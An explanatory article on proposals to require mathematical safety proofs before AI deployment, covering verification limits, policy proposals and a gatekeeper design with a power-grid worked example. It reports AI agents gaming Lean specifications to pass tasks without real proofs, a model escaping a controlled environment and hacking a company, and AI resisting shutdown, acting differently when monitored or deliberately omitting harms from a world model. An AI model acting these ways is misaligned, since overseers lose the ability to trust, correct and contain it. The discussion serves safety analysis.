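# Requiring mathematical safety proofs before AI systems are deployed: what can be proved, and the one-in-100-million risk threshold

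## What it means to prove that an AI system is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a precise written requirement. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, where a single mistake can do serious harm. Some AI researchers and campaigners now want developers to provide a similar proof before releasing a powerful AI system, showing that it stays within stated limits even when somebody is trying to make it fail. Some of them would also require the yearly risk of extinction or loss of control to be below one in 100 million.

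### Why reading a neural network is not enough

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a function: numbers go in (a text or a picture, coded as numbers) and numbers come out. In between sit layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

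output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The same formula can be used in a network that sorts holiday photographs and in one that approves invoices, because their weights differ. No person chooses these weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the network learns its task from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A reader can find the line in an ordinary payment program that refuses amounts above a limit, but a network has no such line, only a very long list of weights.

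In principle, a network's weights and input together determine its output, apart from any deliberate randomness. But it is hard to get from the weights to a statement about the network's behaviour. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, and no tools for running them. The model did accurate arithmetic on parts of the lists of weights, but it often guessed wrongly what the networks were for. For example, it mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on photographs of animals.

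AI systems do much better with tools. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let GPT-6 Astra write its own analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems that could be answered from the weights alone, such as finding the largest output a network can produce. It solved 514 of the 742 problems that depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra did not have. The networks were small, so size was not the obstacle. Predicting what a network will do with real invoices also requires some knowledge of those invoices.

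### Three grades of evidence

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to pay its invoices. One requirement is that the agent must never send a payment above $10,000. The company could use tests, a justified upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof to support the claim that the agent meets this requirement.

The usual way to check this is by testing. The company feeds the agent 30,000 invoices, some of them designed to trick it, and no payment exceeds the limit. The test is useful because any failure would have revealed a fault that the developer could fix. But the claim that the agent will never exceed the limit covers every possible invoice, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why no list of passed tests can establish it. One bad invoice is enough to prove the system unsafe, but a clean record doesn't show whether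 no bad invoice exists or the testers haven't found it yet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites the well-known case of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, only for users to find ways around its safety precautions within a day.

The same 30,000 tests can support a more modest claim called a quantitative guarantee, which is a justified upper bound on the probability of a stated harm. If each payment has the same independent chance p of breaking the limit, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 30,000 and p = 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. At 2,000 payments a day, that could still mean an average of nearly one violation every five days.

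The calculation also assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a million miles without incident would be little evidence of safety if human drivers later became more aggressive around the cars. Engineers can lower the estimated risk by combining safeguards. Two checks that each miss one bad payment in 1,000 will together miss one in a million if they fail independently. But independence is hard to demonstrate, and the second check adds nothing when both misread the same unusual invoice format.

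A proof covers every case, but checking the cases one by one is rarely possible, even for a simple program. An amount stored as a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves.

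Imagine that the company places a small, conventional program between the agent and the bank. The program keeps a list of approved payments, and the invariant is that every amount on the list is at most $10,000. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The list is empty at the start, so the invariant holds.
2. Only one instruction adds a payment to the list, and it runs only after the program has compared the amount with the limit. Every other instruction removes a payment or leaves the list alone. No step can therefore break the invariant.
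3. The program sends the bank nothing except payments from the list.

It follows by induction on the number of steps that the program never sends a payment above $10,000, however long it runs and whatever the agent asks for. The proof requires no knowledge of the agent's weights, which is a large part of its appeal, but it does not establish whether the agent pays the right people.

Kang and Kim point out that some programs can be proved safe, even though a result by Alan Turing implies that no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Turing's result does mean that the search for a proof may fail, and that some safe programs cannot be proved safe within a given system of axioms. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system that contains an AI agent so that it has a proof of safety from the outset, rather than build it first and look for a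 proof later.

### Where a proof can go wrong

A proof that an AI system is safe has three parts. The assumptions are statements about the program's surroundings that are accepted without proof. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and the proof covers only that. The deduction is the series of logical steps from the assumptions to the specification.

Computers now check the deduction. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write the proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that most of the surrounding software doesn't have to be trusted, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever tool produced it. So when an AI system writes the proof, nobody has to trust its reasoning.

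But the kernel is itself a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, got past both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker, according to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026). It took three days to trace the result to a kernel bug. Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix that same day for a flaw that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are very good at finding these flaws.

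Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different fault, which lay outside the kernel. Lean accepted a very short "proof" of the theorem because its compiled code and its logical definitions gave different results. The list of axioms, which Lean prints on request, showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted source should read that list and run more than one checker.

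These bugs are a smaller worry than the other two parts. In *What the Proofs Assume*, the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs, advises readers to worry about the assumptions first, since computers can easily check a proof. That advice fits proofs written in good faith, but it is somewhat less comforting when the author is an AI system that has been rewarded for getting proofs accepted. Even then, the easiest way to cheat is often through the specification. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

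Accidental specification errors can be just as hard to spot. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software along with its proofs, and the proof tool confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check. In one component, the agent had swapped two fields used to derive an encryption key. Nobody had specified their order, so no proof failed, and the mistake was discovered only when the component had to exchange encrypted messages with an existing program. The payment limit has similar gaps. "No payment above $10,000" permits two payments of $9,000 to the same fraudster, and it doesn't specify how to handle an invoice in another currency.

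Some requirements have no known formal specification. For example, nobody has a formula for a good answer to a medical question, whereas a payment limit is a comparison between two numbers. *AutoAssumption* (2026) similarly argues that a proof can establish that an algorithm uses less memory, but that only measurement can assess the quality of a language model's answers, because that quality depends on statistics of the data that researchers do not fully understand.

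A proof's assumptions can also be false. The proof about the payment program assumes that every payment passes through it. If the agent finds a password for the company's online banking, it can send money without using the program, even though the proof is still valid. Kiran Gopinathan's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a real example. He had an AI agent attack a compression program whose core functions came with machine-checked proofs. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory fault in the program's own code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assumed to be correct. It also found a way to crash the part of the program that opens archive files, which no proof covered.

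An explicit list of assumptions shows a reviewer where to look. The seL4 proof assumes, among other things, that about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as its makers describe. Checking those assumptions is much less work than reading the whole kernel for mistakes.

### What the claim is about

Two claims about the same payment agent can sound alike and differ greatly in strength. An average-case claim concerns inputs drawn from some stated distribution D, such as last year's invoices: the probability that a payment exceeds the limit is at most ε. A worst-case claim concerns every input in a stated set X:

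- Average case: Pr[amount(x) > 10,000] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D
- Worst case: amount(x) ≤ 10,000, for every x in X

Suppose one invoice layout in a billion causes the agent to miss the decimal point and pay a hundred times the correct amount. On average this hardly matters, and the company may never see it happen. But a fraudster who discovers the layout will use it on every invoice. Safety against an opponent therefore requires a worst-case claim and careful attention to what X leaves out.

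The type of safety claim is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. Dalrymple and colleagues count both a proof that no violation can occur and a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation as safety guarantees. A developer may also claim that its system never fails but have only tests to support that claim.

A claim about the model or its software also differs from a claim about the world. The software claim "the program never sends the bank a number above 10,000" could be true while the real-world claim "the company never loses more than $10,000 through a mistaken payment" is false. The bank might execute an order twice, or the agent might write to an employee and persuade her to make the transfer by hand. Proving something about consequences requires a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts, and the proof is only as good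 as that description. The seL4 team acknowledges that, for its own kernel too, some assumptions about the physical world always remain and people have to check them by other means.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is missing. A rule that requires approval before release puts this burden on the developer. The company would have to convince a regulator that its agent respects the limit before connecting it to a bank account, and if nobody knows whether it does, the agent stays disconnected. Dalrymple and colleagues want this arrangement for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability, and compare it with the certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

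Under a rule that penalises harm afterwards, the company may connect the agent whenever it likes, even if nobody knows whether the agent is safe. If $50,000 goes missing, the injured party or a public authority generally has to show that the agent caused the loss and, in many legal systems, that the company was at fault.

Requiring approval before release will block some safe systems, and a strict demand for proof makes this certain in principle because some safe programs have no proof of safety. Penalizing developers only after harm occurs lets some unsafe systems through and relies on the threat of paying damages to keep developers careful. That may be enough for a lost payment, because a court can order the company to return the money. A court could not remedy a catastrophe that left nobody to compensate, which is the main reason people who fear that outcome want developers to bear the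 burden beforehand.

Even if developers bear the burden of proof, a regulator must still decide how much evidence to require. It could insist on a mathematical proof or accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the payment agent, a safety case might combine the proof about the small program with test results for the agent and an inspection showing that the agent has no other way to access the bank.

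## Who proposes a proof requirement, and what each proposal demands

AI researchers and campaign groups have called for proof of safety before release since at least 2023, and several members of the US Congress made related demands in 2026. Nearly all put the burden of proof on the developer. They disagree about what the developer should have to prove, and about whether "proof" means a mathematical deduction or convincing evidence.

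### A short list of forbidden behaviours

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented his proposal to a US Senate forum in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He cited the rules for nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

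Russell accepted that "safe" is too general a word for such a rule. As a minimum, he wanted developers to supply proofs that their systems will not cross certain red lines, meaning that they will not do things that are obviously unacceptable. He gave these examples:

- copying themselves or breaking into other computer systems
- divulging classified information relevant to national security
- defaming real people

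Any system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down and leave the market at once, and its provider might also have to pay a fine.

Some of these red lines would be much easier to specify than others. A system copies itself through concrete operations, such as reading its own weights and sending them over a network. A conventional program could block those operations, much as the payment program blocks large amounts. Defamation is harder to specify, because whether "the mayor took a bribe" is defamatory depends on whether she took one, and analyzing the software can't establish that. For classified information, a complete specification would have to list the secrets that the system must not reveal, and the government would be reluctant to give a company that list.

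Russell also proposed the rules because he expected them to push developers into research on making AI systems predictable and controllable, which would help with harder safety problems later. He acknowledged their main limitation, calling them "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety". A system could follow all of his example rules and still help somebody design a pathogen. The statement sets no limit on the probability of catastrophe, so Russell's one-in-100-million threshold is a separate demand.

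Withdrawing a system from the market works only if somebody can reach every copy. For open-source systems, Russell wanted each copy to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. But anyone who can edit a program can delete that code, and Russell noted how easily users remove the safety training from open-source models. In November 2026 he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that chip makers could instead build a security lock into their hardware that nobody can remove, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

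A proof required only at release also does nothing to protect outsiders while a developer is still testing its model. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Russell's first red line forbids this kind of break-in.

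### Stronger evidence for more capable systems

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on large-scale risks from technology, would regulate training as well as release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) classifies AI systems by three properties:

- **Strong autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
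- **Strong generality:** the system has a wide range of uses, can do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, does not.
- **Strong intelligence:** the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

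The more of these properties a system has, the stronger the evidence its developer must provide. The highest tier depends on computing power instead.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system and try to make it misbehave, both with and without access to its internals |
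| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with a national authority | Quantitative guarantee: authorities approve the developer's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: authorities certify the developer's formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill switch and robustness to malicious use, among other specifications |
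| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations for training, or more than 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The small program that checks payments would be in RT0. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert would be in RT2, because it is autonomous and intelligent but not general. Its maker would have to give an upper limit on the risk of major harm, but the institute lets the authorities decide how low that limit should be.

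The leading agent models of 2026 would probably be in RT3. The institute placed o3 in RT2 in early 2025 because it was both general and intelligent. The newer models are at least as capable, so they belong in RT3 if they are also autonomous. Developers build agents to work through many steps alone, and the OpenAI models that hacked a company without human direction clearly meet the definition of autonomous. The invoice agent would also be in RT3 if it ran on such a model, even though its job is narrow, because the definitions depend on what a system can do.

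Some of these models might even be in RT4. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach the training limit in about 116 days. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is over the training limit. The same data centre would also be right at the limit for a system in use, but the institute does not specify whether that limit applies to one copy of a model or to all the copies serving customers at once. The difference is large for a popular product.

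Either classification would keep these models off the market for now. RT4 would prohibit them, and RT3 would restrict them until the developer produced a formal verification, which no developer has published for a model of this kind.

That proof would have to show, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. A modest version requires only that the power go off within a second of someone pressing the switch, whatever the model is doing. Engineers could try to meet it with a separate circuit that the model cannot influence. But a system can also resist before anyone reaches for the switch, for instance by persuading the operator that nothing is wrong or by copying itself to another computer. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers people and other machines, and therefore a world model.

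The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the OpenAI incident, is much less demanding. The largest developers would have to maintain the technical ability to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, according to a statement from Lieu's office. The government could order a shutdown, and the Washington Examiner reports penalties of up to $20 million per violation. A company could comply by having a working switch, without proving that its model can never get around it.

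Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses the same three properties in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), but he would require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before a company develops the most dangerous systems. Under the institute's tiers, a company could train an RT3 system once an authority had approved its plan, and would need the proof only before deployment.

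Aguirre also differs in wanting governments to prevent superhuman general AI, at least until people have the scientific understanding and institutions to develop it safely. He considers such AI inherently uncontrollable. If he is right, no developer could honestly supply the guarantee, so the requirement would amount to a ban. He would reinforce the requirement with hard caps on computation, which governments would enforce partly through security features in AI chips.

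His other main tool is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody can show that the developer was at fault. This would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. More limited systems could qualify for protection from it, so companies would have a financial reason to leave out one of the three properties.

### Computers that refuse unproved programs

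*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, who also co-founded the institute, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, proposes enforcing the requirement in hardware. It relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Powerful chips would check the proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic, so a developer could not run a program without a proof and pay a fine later.

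They want similar checks on other dangerous equipment. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus with drones. The data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, so the attackers would have to defeat several independent barriers.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

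1. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and it will exploit the flaw if it is malicious or works for somebody who is.
3. Such an AI could manipulate people's beliefs and fabricate other kinds of evidence, but it cannot prove a false theorem. People should therefore rely on explicit proofs that a trusted program has checked.

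The first step holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so even the shortest proof could be far too long to write down. A proof may also be missing because the description of the machine is incomplete, in which case the supposed violation might be impossible on the real machine.

The second step is weaker, because a flaw can exist without anyone being able to find it. An attacker could read an encrypted file by guessing its key, and no proof can rule that out. But trying every key for a good modern cipher would take far longer than the age of the universe. Much of computer security, including the cryptography that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend as a model, depends on this gap between what is possible and what an attacker can do in practice.

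They do distinguish between a world that merely turns out to be safe and one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. Their argument makes a good case that proof is needed for that confidence when the opponent is much cleverer than the people checking. It does not establish that an AI without a proof must escape control, although their subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.)

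The proposal would also change how companies build AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would still discover useful algorithms, but AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. The Future of Life Institute suggests the same approach for meeting its RT3 requirement.

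Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that AI would soon be good at writing verified software has held up well, as the security software written by Philipp's agents shows. But nobody has converted a leading language model into verified code. They say that only an AGI might be able to put all of its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have other AI tools extract the algorithms from a trained network.

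### Evidence that falls short of proof

*Affirmative safety* (2024) does not require mathematical proof, but developers would have to show that their activities keep risks below set thresholds. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each. The paper's illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

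The paper gives no time period for these figures, and the period matters. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would be 1,000 times more lenient than the one-in-100-million threshold. If the limit applied separately to each new model, the total risk would grow with the number of models.

Borrowing a threshold from another industry is also complicated. *Affirmative safety* reports that US reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, while the Future of Life Institute describes the requirement as an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. These figures differ by a factor of 100, though both are meant to show how the nuclear industry already handles risk.

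A developer could support its case with tests of the model's behaviour, studies of its internals, and evidence about its training. One suggested test involves 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they detect monitoring. All the models give the same outputs on the chosen inputs, so the developer has to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internals. Success would be a reason to trust the developer's tools on a new model.

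Formal proofs could be part of the case, alongside information security, emergency plans and a good safety culture. This flexibility makes the demand easier to apply to existing neural networks but the thresholds harder to interpret. The paper does not explain how a favourable review of a company's safety culture would help show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. Like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it says that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, and not resume until the developer can manage it.

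Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, also wants approval before release. On 10 September 2026, Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft. Developers would need certification that they can contain their systems, with measures such as kill switches and a requirement that a system get human permission before rewriting itself. Releasing a model without certification would be a crime. He also called for liability and mandatory insurance, which would presumably give insurers a reason to examine the risk themselves.

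Later that month, Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

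Khanna is mainly concerned with who judges the evidence. In October 2026, after several AI companies signed a voluntary pledge, Khanna (2026) objected that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes. Neither his five demands nor the reported summary mentions mathematical proof, so the agency would apparently decide what evidence to accept.

The advocacy group Encode reports that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, suggested companies might release some future models only after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". This uses "proven" even more loosely, because drug approval depends largely on clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence about a sample of patients. His comparison therefore points to something like affirmative safety, without a mathematical proof.

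Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning the development and deployment of superintelligence, with no option for developers to make a safety case. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders's office, also describes a pause on other advanced AI until a new regulator has a process for reviewing models. The definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could arguably cover some existing models.

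### Why some opponents of superintelligence reject the proof standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, but they don't demand a proof of safety. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" with "No." They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle.

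Their main reason is that a proof's assumptions about the physical world may be false, as in the rowhammer attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program that writes only to memory cells 1 and 3 cannot change cell 2, which lies between them. But on real chips, changing cells 1 and 3 rapidly enough can disturb cell 2 electrically and alter its contents.

Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of this kind of problem and list better models of hardware among their research challenges, including limits on the error that arises when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. Once engineers know about rowhammer, they can add the electrical disturbance to the model and prove that a new design resists it. But that proof would not cover undiscovered effects, and a superintelligent system might be better than its designers at finding them. Much of the disagreement is about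 whether people can reliably limit what their physical models leave out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a proof, even if possible, would be worth its cost, and they approve of society taking justified risks. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, ask whether human survival might be worth spending $1 trillion or even $50 trillion on provably safe infrastructure.

The deeper objection is that asking for proof misrepresents the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI development is more like a car heading for a cliff than a car with faulty airbags, where it makes sense to ask how much risk remains and whether the driver should accept it. In their view, building a superintelligence with present methods would predictably kill everyone, and nobody needs an exacting standard of proof to see that it should not go ahead. Demanding near-certainty could weaken their case, because it may suggest that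 developers have already dealt with most of the risk and that critics are worried about the remainder.

This objection depends on their view that disaster is the default outcome. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 1% would still have good reason to ask developers for strong evidence, and would need some standard for judging it. The objection also has less force against narrower requirements such as Russell's, which does not ask for a proof that a superintelligence will be good. A proof that software blocks one route for self-replication could be useful even if it depends on assumptions about the hardware.

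People can also support legal limits on AI without agreeing about proof. Khanna told CNBC that his bill drew on talks with AI safety groups, and Stan lists Yudkowsky and Soares's institute among them.

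## How a proof about an AI system's effects would be built

The proof about the payment program covered only the numbers the program sends to a bank. A proof that an AI system will not black out a city or help start an epidemic has to cover what happens after the system acts, so it needs a description of the world as well as the software. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general design for such proofs and called the approach guaranteed safe AI.

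### World model, specification and verifier

The world model takes a starting situation and the AI system's actions, and returns the sequences of events (trajectories) that could follow, usually with a probability for each. The specification classifies each trajectory as safe or unsafe.

The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification as inputs. If it succeeds, it produces a guarantee, which may be a proof that no trajectory is unsafe or an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe one. If it fails, there is no guarantee, but the failure doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

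Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. They use "verifier" broadly, so the lowest grades include ordinary testing.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A group of human judges | Improvised tests |
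| 2 | Causal models from an AI system, which people compare with known scientific models | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | An automated search for failures that uses only the system's outputs |
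| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI system writes and people audit | An automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
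| 8 | – | – | The same, with a measure of how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, but a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. If a level 10 proof relies on a level 1 world model, the proof is correct only for a simulator that nobody understands.

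A proof at level 5 of the world-model scale uses no world model. For example, the claim that the payment program never sends a number above 10,000 holds whatever the bank, the customers or the weather do, because it is only about the program's output. For the same reason, it cannot rule out physical harm.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They propose instead listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe in every case. A model of a crossing, for example, could allow each pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. A car that is safe under this model is safe whatever the pedestrians intend, but it may have to drive very slowly.

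### The rule for deployment

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme to develop this approach. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a rule for deciding when a system may be used. In symbols, the developer may deploy it only if

Pr[trajectory is unsafe | C] ≤ p, for every C in I

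Here C is a starting condition, I is the set of all plausible starting conditions, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The probability of an unsafe trajectory must be at most p for every starting condition in I.

This limit applies to the worst case. If a system never fails from 999 starting conditions but fails half the time from one more, its average failure rate is 0.05%, but its failure rate under ARIA's rule is 50%. The set I is normally infinite, so tests alone cannot show that a system meets the rule.

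Under this rule, people still have to decide which conditions are plausible and choose p and the period it covers. Removing an awkward condition from I lowers the reported risk without making the system any safer. Dalrymple wanted social scientists to develop ways for the people affected to make these decisions together.

The probability is also calculated inside the world model. If the model leaves out a way for the system to cause harm, that harm contributes nothing to the result.

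### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's plan for meeting the rule is called a gatekeeper. It lets people use a powerful AI system without trusting it, in roughly these steps:

1. Human experts, with help from AI systems, write the world model and the specification. Teams of people audit both.
2. The untrusted AI system proposes a plan and supplies a proof that the plan meets the specification. It can also propose a smaller neural network to run the equipment, with a proof about that network.
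3. A small, trusted verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead. If not, a backup policy takes over, which may perform worse but is safe in a wider range of situations.
5. While the plan runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model and switches to the backup if they no longer agree.

The design depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. It takes some work to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The factors are a simple certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer easy to check. The verifier, like Lean's kernel, can be small. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

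People still need to understand the world model and the specification, and this is the weakest point of the design because AI systems would help write both. A system could leave out one cause of harm, by mistake or on purpose, and later propose a plan that causes that harm. The proof would be valid, and the verifier would accept it. Human auditors would have to notice the omission in what might be a very long document.

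### A worked example: keeping an island's lights on

Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one early demonstration. A much simplified grid is enough to show how the parts fit together.

An island has generators and a battery that holds up to 25 megawatt-hours (MWh). Every five minutes, an AI system proposes the generators' power output for the next five minutes, from 50 to 110 megawatts (MW) in steps of 10. Running the generators at low power saves fuel, but the battery then has to cover any shortfall. The specification is that the battery never has to supply more energy than it holds, because that would cause a blackout.

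The world model makes these assumptions:

- Demand never exceeds 110 MW.
- The generators produce what the controller orders. They can cut their output at once but can raise it by only 10 MW every five minutes.
- The battery can cover any shortfall immediately, and its charge reading is exact.
- The operator can discard surplus power when the battery is full.
- The generators accept orders only from the gatekeeper.

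The backup policy is to raise output by 10 MW every five minutes until it reaches 110 MW. The battery must always hold enough energy to cover the shortfall while output rises. If output is 80 MW and demand jumps to 110 MW, the backup raises output to 90 MW, leaving a shortfall of 20 MW. Five minutes is a twelfth of an hour, so the battery loses 20/12, or 1.67 MWh. In the next period the shortfall is 10 MW and the battery loses another 0.83 MWh, after which output meets demand. The reserve needed at 80 MW is therefore 2.5 MWh. The same calculation gives 0.83 MWh at 90 MW and 12.5 MWh at 50 MW.

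Write b for the battery's charge, g for the proposed output and R(g) for the reserve needed at that output. The verifier accepts the proposal only if

b − (110 − g)/12 ≥ R(g)

The left side is the charge that would remain after five minutes of maximum demand. Suppose the battery holds 4 MWh and the AI system proposes cutting output from 90 to 80 MW. In the worst case 1.5 MWh would remain, less than the required 2.5 MWh, so the verifier rejects the cut. Staying at 90 MW would leave 2.33 MWh, well above the 0.83 MWh needed, so the system can propose that instead. If the battery held 6 MWh, the original cut would have passed.

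The proof that the battery never runs out works like the one for the payment program. The invariant is that the charge is at least the reserve needed for the current output.

1. The operator starts the system only when the invariant holds.
2. If the verifier accepts a proposal, its test ensures that the invariant still holds five minutes later.
3. If the verifier refuses, the backup raises output. The battery loses at most the energy set aside for this step of the climb, so it still holds enough for the remaining steps.

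Here the set I consists of every combination of charge and output that satisfies the invariant. Starting from any of these, the probability of a blackout in the world model is zero, however badly the AI system forecasts demand.

The assumptions about the island are less certain. Suppose engineers estimate that demand will exceed 110 MW on at most one day in 100,000 and that a generator will fail on at most one day in 10,000, and they treat the other assumptions as certain. The probability that an assumption fails on a given day is then at most 0.00011. Dalrymple and colleagues explain how to include this uncertainty in the guarantee. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 365 days, this gives about 96%. The remaining 4% comes entirely from the engineers' estimates of how often equipment fails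 and demand surges, so the island could strengthen the guarantee by buying a spare generator, but not by improving the proof.

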